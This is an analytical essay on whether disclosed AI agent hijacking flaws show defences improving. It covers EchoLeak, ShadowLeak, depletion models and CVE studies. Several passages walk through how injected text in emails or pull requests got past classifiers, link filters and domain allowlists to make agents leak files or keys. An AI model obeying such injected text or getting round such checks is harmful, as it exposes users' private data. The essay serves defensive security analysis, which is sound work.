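# What publicly disclosed agent hijacking flaws show about the progress of defences

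## How AI agents are hijacked and how the flaws become public

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, to carry out tasks for a user. Much of the text an agent reads, such as web pages, incoming mail, shared documents and code comments, comes from other people, some of whom may be hostile. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It becomes agent hijacking when the agent then takes an action the attacker wants, such as sending out a file or running a program. Since 2023, researchers and vendors have regularly published such flaws in products from most of the large AI companies. Judging whether these reports reflect failing defences or just more people looking for flaws requires knowing how hijacking works and how the flaws become public.

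### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a retrieved email and the model's own earlier output. Its only operation is to predict what comes next. In SQL injection, a similar-looking weakness in databases, text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a database command. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which confine the visitor's text to a slot that the database engine never executes. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models have no such slot, and that developers may therefore never fully mitigate prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can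 manipulate into using privileges they lack.

Vendors do label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to obey some sources and treat others only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether those labels survive inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell the labels apart. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the trace that a label leaves. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool output, the label a command hidden in a web page would carry. Sounding like the user outweighed the label: on four open-weight models, the probe still gave that text an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent of being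 the user's, and never more than 20 per cent of being a tool's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate was 2 per cent where the injected command registered as least user-like and 70 per cent where it registered as most user-like.

Models nonetheless refuse many injections. A model might ignore a command because it came from a web page, or because it resembles attacks seen in training. Only refusal based on the source would carry over to attacks nobody has tried before, and Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on resemblance. Their probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may be better at telling commands apart by source. If they are not, old attacks will stop working while new ones still succeed, and whether a test shows progress will depend on which attacks it includes.

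Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the attacker has no access to the model and plants text in content it reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. Attackers normally hijack a user's agent through indirect injection, and the victim is that user. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term prompt injection, distinguishes both forms from jailbreaking, in which people trick a model into producing something its vendor forbids. He complains that developers who confuse injection with jailbreaking dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, when it puts their own customers' data at risk.

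### The three conditions for data theft

An agent's tools limit the harm an injection can do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Even the ability to load an image or display a link can meet the third condition, because the agent can put stolen text in the address. An agent with access to an email account meets the first two conditions, since the account holds private correspondence and accepts messages from strangers. If the agent can also send mail, it meets all three.

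Removing any one condition stops the theft but not every hijacking, because an agent that runs code can damage a machine without sending data anywhere. The conditions also help explain how vendors respond. Willison listed fourteen earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app. He wrote that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This kind of fix protects the data but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

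For that reason, the most useful thing to count is the injection path. This is one distinct route through a product, made up of the point where hostile text enters, what the agent then does, and how the effect leaves. Closing an exit blocks every path that uses it, but paths that share an entrance with those and leave by another exit stay open.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office applications, meets all three conditions. To answer an employee's question, it searches the mailbox, files and chats that the employee can see, then places the relevant passages in the model's prompt. Anyone can email that employee. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak whatever was in its prompt, including internal files. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Aim's co-founder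 Adir Gruss said his team had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' account of the flaw, describes how the attack got past several of Microsoft's defences. A classifier screened incoming text for injection attempts, but the email passed because it read like ordinary business instructions to a human recipient. A filter stripped outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual notation for them and missed an equivalent one. The browser then refused to load images from domains outside an approved list, but one of Microsoft's own services was on that list and would fetch outside addresses on request, so it relayed the data. Copilot also normally cites the documents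 behind an answer, and the email suppressed the citation.

Two of these barriers, the link filter and the domain list, are conventional web security, and an engineer can permanently close a gap in either. Gaps in the classifier are harder to close. Ravia points out that good training data for such classifiers is scarce because an injection can hide in almost any topic, tone or language.

Aim called the attack "zero-click", but the attacker model in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), assumes that the victim at least occasionally uses Copilot, for example to summarise recent mail. An ordinary question brings the hostile email into the prompt, Copilot's answer contains an image, and the browser requests that image as it would any other, with the stolen text in the address. The victim never has to open the email, click a link or approve an action.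 Aim knew of no administrator setting that would have helped.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered in February 2024, that also began with an email and pulled sensitive text out of the inbox, but the user had to click a link before any data left. Microsoft fixed it that July. EchoLeak followed the same pattern but sent the data out without a click. Willison, in a note on the day of publication, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, while Ravia presents it as a new class of flaw. Willison's view is more convincing about the cause, but defenders are still worse off without the click, since a wary user no longer offers any protection.

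### From private report to public record

Security researchers mostly follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and publish after a fix or a fixed period, commonly 90 days. In *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre for such reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation (often called triage), remediation, public awareness and deployment. The finder may be an academic, a start-up with a product to sell, as Aim was, or a rival vendor. For example, Microsoft's threat intelligence team found that a GitHub integration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could expose secret credentials.

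EchoLeak took longer to fix than the customary 90 days. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried to fix it in April 2025 but found more problems related to the flaw in May. Aim held back its research until the repair was complete. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Gruss, who counted five months in all, thought this was very slow and attributed it partly to the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft deployed the fix before the public knew about the flaw, and customers had nothing to install.

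The flaw became public on 11 June 2025. Microsoft issued an advisory, a vendor's public notice of a flaw and its fix, which reported no exploitation in the wild. Aim published its write-up the same day, and the flaw received a CVE record, a uniquely numbered entry in the international public list of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record with its history, shows that Microsoft had reserved the number on 9 April. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3, or critical, on the CVSS severity scale of 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high, because its analysts did not accept Microsoft's judgements that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could tamper slightly with data.

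The record describes the flaw in one sentence, as a command injection that discloses information over a network. It doesn't mention the email, the image or the relay, which are public only because Aim chose to write them up. Aim's write-up also describes three ways to get data out, one that needed a click, one that needed the victim to accept an invitation, and one that needed neither. Counting by injection path gives three flaws, but they share a single CVE number. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, holds a later record, *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), which describes a flaw in Word's Copilot in nearly the same words and with the same score. The two entries don't contain enough information to tell whether the paths were related.

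EchoLeak might easily have left no public record. Cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they could fix without their customers' help, as Microsoft acknowledged in *Toward greater transparency* (2024). In that post, published a year before EchoLeak, Microsoft committed to issuing CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything. The commitment covers only flaws that Microsoft itself rates critical, so a lesser flaw in a hosted assistant can still be fixed without any public trace unless its finder publishes it.

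Flaws can also go unpublicised after a vendor dismisses a report or pays for it. Many vendors run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws within a stated scope. Researcher Aonan Guan showed that hostile text in pull requests and issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site, could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secret keys. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, GitHub at first dismissed his finding as a known issue that it could not reproduce, but later paid him $500. Anthropic rated the severity of its flaw 9.4, slightly higher than EchoLeak's, and paid $100. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, and the cases are public because Guan disclosed them himself.

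Real attacks may be even harder to detect than flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that its finders reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in early August. The flaw let data leave from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not detect the leak. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak harmed no customers may well be right, but the vendor of a hosted product is often the only party with the logs to check such a claim.

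### Three readings of the stream

The published flaws allow at least three readings. The most hopeful is that such flaws are becoming rarer because vendors remove injection paths faster than new features create them. SQL injection followed this course. By David C's account, it peaked around 2010 and became rare in websites after a decade of breaches had forced better defaults on developers. If agents are following the same course, the same amount of searching should find fewer working injection paths in each product over time.

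A less hopeful reading is that there are as many flaws as ever but they are harder to find, so each discovery takes more skilled human and machine time. EchoLeak, which took three months of work and a string of bypasses, fits this reading, but one case cannot establish a trend, and nobody recorded how much effort the earlier Copilot flaw took to find. Under this reading, the number of publicly disclosed flaws could rise or fall, depending on how many people are searching and how good their tools are.

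The flaws may also have moved to new surfaces. A surface is any part of a product through which hostile text can reach the agent or the agent's actions can do harm. Vendors keep adding surfaces, such as connectors to outside services, memory, and the power to run code. New flaws could then replace the ones that vendors fixed, so the total would not fall. More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a mail assistant may become much harder to attack in the same year that its vendor releases a coding agent that a comment on a web page can hijack.

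## What a count of disclosed flaws can and cannot show

A rising number of published flaws is compatible with all three readings, and so is a falling one. For any period, the number is the product of four quantities:

disclosures = products in use × injection paths per product × share found × share published

Better defences mainly reduce the number of ways to hijack each product, and they may also reduce the share of these flaws that researchers find. The number of products depends on what companies release and people adopt, and the share of found flaws that is published depends on what finders and vendors choose to reveal.

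Suppose there are 10 agent products with 20 injection flaws each, and researchers find and publish 10 per cent of them, or 20 flaws. A few years later there are 40 products, vendors have cut the flaws in each to 10, and a larger group of researchers finds and publishes 25 per cent, or 100 flaws. The published count has risen fivefold even though each product has half as many flaws as before.

In this example, someone who uses a single product is better off, because the average number of undiscovered paths per product has fallen from 18 to 7.5. But an attacker who doesn't care which product he breaks into has more to choose from, because the total across all products has risen from 180 to 300.

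The example assumes that the share of flaws published stays constant, but in practice it changes. When Microsoft decided in 2024 to issue CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services, it raised that share without changing any product. The unpublished share can be very large. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search ordinary software, produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries. Some of the findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers may still be repairing others. Even so, if a tenth of the findings became entries, the published total would rise about eighteenfold with no change in the software.

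### The depletion model

Software engineers have long tried to estimate how many flaws remain in a program from the rate at which people find them. The simplest approach assumes that a program starts with N0 flaws, that each is equally likely to be found next, and that every find leads to a fix. The number of finds per year is then proportional to the number of flaws left, and the total found by time t is

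N(t) = N0(1 − e^(−bt))

where b is the rate at which searchers find each remaining flaw. The total climbs quickly at first, then levels off as it approaches the ceiling N0. With 20 flaws and a b of 0.5 per year, searchers find about eight in the first year, five in the second and three in the third. Someone who saw only those three numbers could fit the curve and infer that four or five flaws remained.

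Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* applied this model to security flaws in 2004. A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* set out the conditions the model needs. The software must not change much except through fixes. The measure of time must reflect effort, so that a month in which 100 people search counts for more than a month in which ten do. People must also test the software under the conditions it will meet in use, which for security means whatever input an attacker might send.

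Agent products do not meet these conditions, because their vendors keep adding features that bring new paths. Suppose the vendor in the example above adds eight paths a year. The number of open paths shrinks or grows until searchers remove them as fast as the vendor adds them, so the finds settle at eight a year instead of tailing off. At a b of 0.5, that happens when 16 paths are open. If search effort then doubles, the finds rise for a while and return to eight a year, but only eight paths are open. The yearly count is the same, although the product has become twice as hard to attack by this measure. In the long run, the count reflects how quickly the vendor creates flaws and shows little about how many are open.

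Vendors also replace the underlying model, and some injections that worked on the old model may fail on the new one, while others may start to work. Attack paths can therefore close or reopen without anyone finding a flaw or changing the surrounding code, and a total that spans several model versions mixes paths that were never open at the same time.

Rewording causes a deeper problem. When a programmer corrects a faulty memory operation, that flaw is gone, but a prompt injection is written in ordinary language, which an attacker can rephrase endlessly. If every wording that works counts as a flaw, N0 has no limit and the curve never reaches a ceiling, however good the product is. An automated attack tool could add thousands of "flaws" in an afternoon by rephrasing one trick. A vendor could just as easily train its model to refuse those wordings and report them all as fixed without fixing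 the underlying weakness.

The number of injection paths is limited because a product has only so many entrances, tools and exits. If outside text can enter an agent at five points, the agent can take four kinds of action, and the effects can leave in three ways, there are at most 60 paths. Closing one exit lowers that maximum to 40. If an attacker later uses new wording to get through a path the vendor had fixed, that counts as a recurrence. It is evidence that the fix failed, but it doesn't add a new path.

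Counting by path still requires judgement. In *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study of the OpenBSD operating system, Ozment and Schechter's hardest decision was whether to count related reports as one flaw or several. They merged closely related flaws identified within a few days of each other. Anyone counting injection paths must decide whether, for example, an email and a calendar invitation are one path or two. Either answer works if the counter applies it to every year.

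### The dispute over ordinary software

Even in conventional software, researchers have disagreed about whether finding flaws leaves fewer to find. Rescorla studied four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He counted the flaws found in each quarter after release and tried to fit a straight line and an exponential decay to the counts. Neither showed a significant decline for any of the systems. When he grouped flaws by the year developers introduced them, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He also pooled all 1,391 flaws, which he acknowledged would exaggerate depletion, and estimated their half-life at about two and a half years. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

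Ozment and Schechter reached a different answer for OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They used the system's source-code history to trace each flaw reported over seven and a half years to the release that introduced it, then counted only the flaws already present in the version they started with. Reports of those flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

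The choice of system is a likelier explanation for the disagreement than better data. Rescorla's database often failed to list older affected versions, which made flaws look younger than they were, but both he and Ozment note that this error would make depletion look stronger. Ozment and Schechter picked OpenBSD partly because, if even its developers' efforts had produced no decline, less careful projects presumably would not show one either. Their result is good evidence that sustained work can deplete the flaws in a fixed body of code, but much weaker evidence that this usually happens.

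The OpenBSD study also suggests how to look for depletion in agents. It counted only original flaws, which came close to holding the software constant. Including later flaws would have made depletion harder to see, because 53 of the 140 flaws came in with later releases. The equivalent for an agent would be to list the entrances, actions and exits a product had on a given date and follow only those.

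*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the Firefox browser. In both, the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time, but in newly written code it fluctuated without steady improvement. So the old code became safer while developers kept making mistakes in new code. The same pattern would be bad for the security of agents, because they consist largely of new features.

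Depletion was also slow where it did occur. Half of the original OpenBSD flaws reported during the study took at least 2.6 years to come to light, and the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Many agent products are younger than 2.6 years, so a similar decline could be under way but not yet visible. Shi and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that the newest releases can look safer than they are because people have not yet found their flaws.

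None of these studies could adjust for search effort. Rescorla's only measure of it was the number of flaws found, which was what he wanted to explain. Ozment and Schechter had the same problem because vulnerability reports do not record how many people looked, for how long or with what skill. The halving in OpenBSD could therefore partly reflect waning interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, give some reason to take this seriously. They found that in Mozilla and the Tomcat web server, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

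For agents, a count of disclosed flaws probably understates progress. The field is young and AI tools have made it much easier to search for flaws, so growing effort could raise the count even as defences improve. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that disclosures of software flaws of all kinds more than doubled in 2026, so a similar rise for agents would not by itself indicate a problem with agents. They still consider it an open question whether the supply of undiscovered flaws is being depleted.

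### How often two finders hit the same flaw

Researchers can estimate the total number of flaws from how many are found by more than one team, without directly measuring how much effort went into the search. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. If one team finds n1 flaws, a second team working independently finds n2, and m flaws appear on both lists, the total is roughly n1 × n2 / m.

The overlap between two teams' finds helps to show whether flaws have become rarer or harder to find. Suppose two teams each find 20 flaws, and four are on both lists. The estimated total is 100. A few years later, with the same effort, each team finds only ten. If two of those overlap, the estimate is 50, so there are half as many flaws and each is as easy to find as before. If only one overlaps, the estimate is still 100, so the flaws have become harder to find. Each team's count falls from 20 to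 ten in both cases. With numbers this small, the difference between one shared flaw and two could be chance, so a useful estimate would need many more reports.

Published estimates of overlap vary with what the researchers counted. Ozment looked at 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004, and confirmed that at least two people had independently reported 14 of them, or 7.7 per cent. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a larger set of mostly serious flaws and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 3.4 per cent for the OpenSSL encryption library to 21.9 per cent for Android, with Chrome at 10.8 per cent and Firefox at 14 per cent. Both studies probably undercount, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public.

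The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon give RAND's estimate that outsiders independently discovered 5.7 per cent of them per year. CyberScoop reported that the share was 0.87 per cent after 90 days and 40 per cent after 14 years. Because the share depends so heavily on the period chosen, comparing the overlap in discoveries for two agent products makes sense only if the vendors kept reports open for about the same length of time.

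The estimate also assumes that the teams work independently, but flaw finders often don't. Ozment points out that they use similar tools, concentrate on the same small security-critical parts of a product, and rush to try newly published techniques. Each of these habits increases the overlap between the teams' findings, which makes the estimate of the total number of flaws too low.

AI has made duplicate reports harder to interpret. Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the first reports were still confidential (quoted in Bagnall, 2026, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" for the same reason, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. If two researchers ask the same model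 to attack the same agent, their matching results may reflect what that model tends to find more than a shortage of flaws. A rise in duplicate reports is therefore good evidence that flaws are running out only when the finders used different methods.

### Two declines with known causes

Two kinds of flaw have become less common in conventional software, and the cause of each is reasonably clear. Memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, made up 76 per cent of vulnerabilities in Google's Android platform in 2019 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in languages such as Rust that prevent most of these errors, while leaving much of the old code in place. In the depletion model, Google nearly stopped adding flaws to the pool, and ordinary finding and fixing reduced the number already there.

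The second example is Chrome, where Google introduced Site Isolation on desktop computers in 2018. This feature runs pages from different websites in separate operating-system processes. Before then, an error in the code that displays pages could let one site read or alter another, a class of flaw called universal cross-site scripting. Reports of that class fell after the change. Programmers still made errors in the display code, but the separation stopped many of those errors from exposing other sites. Google kept paying outsiders to report Chrome flaws, so a general loss of interest in the browser is unlikely to explain the fall, although some researchers may have moved on to classes of flaw that had become more rewarding.

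The Chrome change resembles what vendors do when they block the routes by which an agent can send data out. In both cases, the faulty component still makes mistakes, but they have less effect. Agents have no close equivalent of the Android change yet, because no one has built a language model that reliably keeps instructions and data apart.

The Android percentages alone are weaker evidence than a falling rate, because a share can fall when something else grows. If a platform had 76 memory-safety flaws out of 100 one year and 76 out of 400 a few years later, their share would drop from 76 to 19 per cent even though their number had not changed. In Android's case the number fell too, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 by Google's count. Similarly, if email attacks account for a shrinking share of published hijackings, mail assistants may have become safer, or researchers may have found many more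 flaws in coding agents. Telling which happened requires knowing how many new paths researchers found per product for a similar amount of searching.

### What each reading predicts

Since nobody records search effort, the best approach is to compare several kinds of evidence that would differ under each of the three readings. Counts and effort cannot show whether flaws have become rarer or harder to find, because in both cases a researcher finds fewer in a month's work. Ozment and Schechter describe an earlier proposal by Schechter to use the market price of an undiscovered flaw to measure the labour needed to find one. That would be more informative than a count, but a high price could mean that few flaws remain or that many remain and all are difficult to find. Vendors also set bounties to suit their budgets, so bounties only loosely reflect the cost of finding flaws.

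Rediscovery and recurrence are more useful for this purpose. Two people searching independently should find the same flaws about as often as before if flaws have only become rarer, and less often if each flaw has become harder to find. Recurrence depends on how vendors fixed earlier flaws. Removing the path an attack used also stops reworded versions of it, while training the model to refuse known attacks only makes the path harder to use. The location of disclosed flaws is the best test of whether flaws have moved, provided the comparison covers old and new surfaces separately. The predictions below assume that search effort stays steady and that finders work independently.

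| Evidence | Flaws are becoming rarer | Flaws are becoming harder to find | Flaws are moving to new surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count per product | Falls | Falls | Falls on old surfaces and rises on new ones |
| Effort per find | Rises | Rises | Rises on old surfaces but is low on new ones |
| Bounty prices for the same harm | Rise | Rise | Rise for old surfaces and start low for new ones |
| Rediscovery | Stays about the same | Falls | High on new surfaces, where many people find the same obvious flaws |
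| Recurrence after a fix | Rare | Continues, but each new attack takes more work | Rare on old surfaces, though similar flaws appear in new features |
| Location | Declines on old and new surfaces alike | Same surfaces as before | Concentrated in recently added features |

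## Evidence from public vulnerability databases

Public vulnerability databases list flaws from thousands of products in one format, so they are an obvious place to look for a trend in agent hijacking. But in 2026 the number of records rose steeply for software of every kind. Lbath and colleagues, in a study led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted 39,638 CVE records published between January and October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly number almost quadrupled from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

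### The surge in all software flaws

The increase affected every class of flaw and about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue CVE records. Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) accounted for two thirds of the increase. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier, compared with a maximum yearly growth of 1.3 times between 2019 and 2025. Third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, issued only 1.6 times as many. Vendors always had access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues infer that vendors have gained the most so far from AI tools that search for flaws.

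The records contain little direct evidence of AI's role. Between January and October 2026, 2,290 of them credited an AI system with the discovery, up from 268 in 2025 but still less than 3 per cent of the total. The true number must be higher, because most records don't list the finder's tools.

The credits also give a rough measure of search effort, which the older studies of operating systems lacked. About 43 per cent of the 2026 records name a finder. Between January and October they credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70 per cent of the credits went to people or groups whom no earlier record had named. The newcomers' share had fallen every year since 2022, to 51 per cent in 2025. Many more people are evidently searching, but the number of finders grew 2.6-fold while the number of records grew 2.1-fold, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. That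 drop could mean that flaws are becoming rarer or harder to find, but it could also reflect less effort per finder. A newcomer who reports one flaw with an AI tool's help has not put in the same effort as a professional who spends a year on one browser, and the records don't show how long anyone's tools ran.

The flaws were also more serious. The share of records rated high or critical (a CVSS score of 7 or more) rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in July to October 2026. The rise persists when comparing only the same issuers and the same types of flaw, although among a fixed set of issuers the share had already been climbing from 38 per cent in 2023. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, severe bugs at least ten years old were disclosed 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. At least part of the surge therefore comes from old flaws that had gone undiscovered,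 and the researchers saw no sign that these were running out.

Vendors have not become faster at fixing reported flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, gives them 120 days. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median wait for a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. By that standard, EchoLeak's fix was slow but not extraordinary, taking five months by the count of Aim's co-founder. Many reports lead to no fix. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 per cent of the reports that finders sent them in bulk, compared with 58 to 94 per cent in programmes that selected their reports carefully. Finders usually wait for a fix before publishing, so this backlog could keep producing new records even if people stopped searching for flaws.

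The number of agent flaws can rise while their share of all records falls. If the databases had gained 100 agent flaws in the first ten months of 2025 and 200 in the same months of 2026, the count would have doubled, but their share of all records would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.22 per cent. The share would have stayed at 0.25 per cent only if the 2026 count had reached about 226.

Dividing by all records corrects for a general increase in the search for flaws only if the increase was as large for agents as for other software, which is doubtful. Agent products contain hardly any ten-year-old code, so searches of old code would find few flaws in them. An AI tool can spot a faulty memory operation by reading source code, but finding an injection path often requires running the product, because the path depends on how the model responds to a piece of text. Google Threat Intelligence Group's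 *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is changing the types of flaw discovered as well as the pace of discovery. If AI tools have so far helped more with ordinary bugs than with injections, agents' share of all records could fall without agents becoming any safer.

### Flaws that need a model

Counting agent flaws also requires a way to recognise them, because most flaws in AI software could occur in any program. For example, a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for language models, let attackers run their own code when someone loaded a crafted model file. The attack succeeded before the model produced any output, so training the model to resist hostile instructions would not have helped.

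Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, counted only flaws that an attacker must involve a language model to exploit. They started with the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and collected every matching entry from the US National Vulnerability Database, GitHub's advisory database and the Open Source Vulnerabilities database. Removing duplicates left 2,888 records. Five researchers labelled these independently, tracing how each exploit worked, and settled disagreements by discussion. Only 41 records, or 1.4 per cent, met the definition. Another 75 concerned systems built on language models but did not depend on anything the model did. The figure of 41 is cautious because the researchers excluded cases with too little evidence, but they report a similarly low proportion in another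 dataset, 11 of 1,229.

Not all of these 41 are agent hijackings. In 20 of them, the application executed code or an expression that the model had generated, and in seven it ran a database query. Seven more involved a model choosing tools or filling in their arguments, which comes closest to hijacking an agent. In the other seven, software displayed or processed the model's output unsafely. The definition covers direct as well as indirect injection.

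Twenty-one of the 41 flaws are rated critical, a much larger share than in ordinary software, though Ma and colleagues give the gap as 30.3 percentage points in one place and 35.1 in another. They also tested whether AI could repair the flaws, pairing each of five repair agents with each of four models. The success rate of these 20 combinations was on average 10.8 percentage points lower than on conventional flaws. Sixteen of them fixed no flaws in at least one of three categories: generated queries, agent actions and displayed output. On average, 72.3 per cent of the patches blocked the attack or kept the software working, but not both.

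That experiment did not test ways to make models themselves harder to fool. To get repeatable results, the researchers replayed fixed attack payloads and checked whether the repaired code stopped them. This meant the repair agents had the easier job of limiting what a misled model can do, and they still did badly.

An earlier study, *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), used a broader definition. It examined 529 flaws reported since November 2022 in 77 popular open-source projects. Two thirds of the flaws came from huntr. The researchers classed 98, or 18.5 per cent, as specific to language models, but 54 of those involved mishandled resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. The Transformers flaw is of this kind, and Ma and colleagues would not count it. Only 24 of the 529 flaws, or 4.5 per cent, arose because software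 used a model's output without checking it. This category includes prompt injection.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) analysed GitHub's security advisories. A keyword search for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "mcp" returned 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The researchers discarded 35 about packages with no real connection to language models, then drew 100 at random from the remaining 260. Two researchers labelled each advisory using a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. They marked 18 as prompt injection and 20 as excessive agency, meaning that the model had more permissions or autonomy than it needed. Ten advisories received both labels. Because the sample was only 100 advisories, the share of prompt injection among the 260 could be anywhere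 from about 12 to 25 per cent.

| Study | Records examined | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 529 flaws in 77 popular open-source projects, from late 2022 | Caused by unchecked model output, including prompt injection | 24 (4.5%) |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 records for 230 open-source components, 2023 to 2025 | Impossible to exploit without a model | 41 (1.4%) |
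| Shifat and colleagues | 100 advisories sampled from 260, January 2025 to January 2026 | Labelled as prompt injection | 18 (18%) |

Differences in how the researchers built their samples largely explain why prompt injection's share appears to fall by two thirds and then rise about thirteenfold across the three studies. Ma and colleagues kept every record for each component, whatever the flaw, which made the total large and the share small. Shifat and colleagues kept only advisories that mentioned language models, which removed many ordinary flaws before they began counting. The definitions also differ, and the periods overlap, so the same flaw could appear in all three studies. The first two studies relied on huntr for their flaws or their list of components, so their results also partly reflect where that platform offered money.

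### The search for a yearly series

The share of each year's CVE records filed under CWE-1427, the weakness class for untrusted input that reaches a model's prompt, would not give a reliable trend for 2023 to 2026, because issuers often file such flaws under older classes. In Ma and colleagues' dataset, four classes of injection flaw that long predate language models account for 65.9 per cent of the 41 cases. Among the 18 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled as prompt injection, the most common classes were command injection, with five, and cross-site scripting, with four. No other class appeared more than three times, so CWE-1427 covered at most a sixth of the advisories. If issuers used CWE-1427 more over time, its share would rise even if the number of injection flaws stayed the same.

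Searching the text of the records is not much better. Shifat and colleagues found that GitHub's advisories have no field showing whether a model was involved, so they had to read them. One advisory in their study correctly classifies a flaw as code injection, but that class does not show that the attack works through prompt templates and text the model generates.

Another way to query the databases is to count the advisories for named agents. OWASP did this for 53 open-source projects, using data from April 2026, according to VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives the five highest totals: 57 for the workflow platform n8n, 22 for Claude Code, 15 for AutoGPT, 13 for Dify and 11 for Roo-Code. These totals do not separate advisories by year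 or cause, so an ordinary login flaw counts as much as a hijacking.

Adding dates to the advisory counts would not make them a reliable measure of progress. Claude Code first appeared in 2025, so there are no earlier years to compare it with. The totals also depend on how willing each vendor is to publish. Anthropic, Google and GitHub issued no advisories for the coding-agent flaws that Aonan Guan reported to them, and a vendor that published every such case would look worse than one that published none. Seven of the surveyed projects also released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours, so a year's advisories describe many different versions of the same agent.

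If 18 per cent of the 260 relevant GitHub advisories involved prompt injection, there were roughly 47 in the 13 months that Shifat and colleagues covered. At the 2025 rate, about 51,500 CVE records would have appeared in that time, or roughly 1,100 for each prompt-injection advisory. Some GitHub advisories have no CVE number, so this is more a comparison of sizes than a true share. With so few prompt-injection advisories, a change in labelling or in one vendor's publishing habits could easily hide a real trend.

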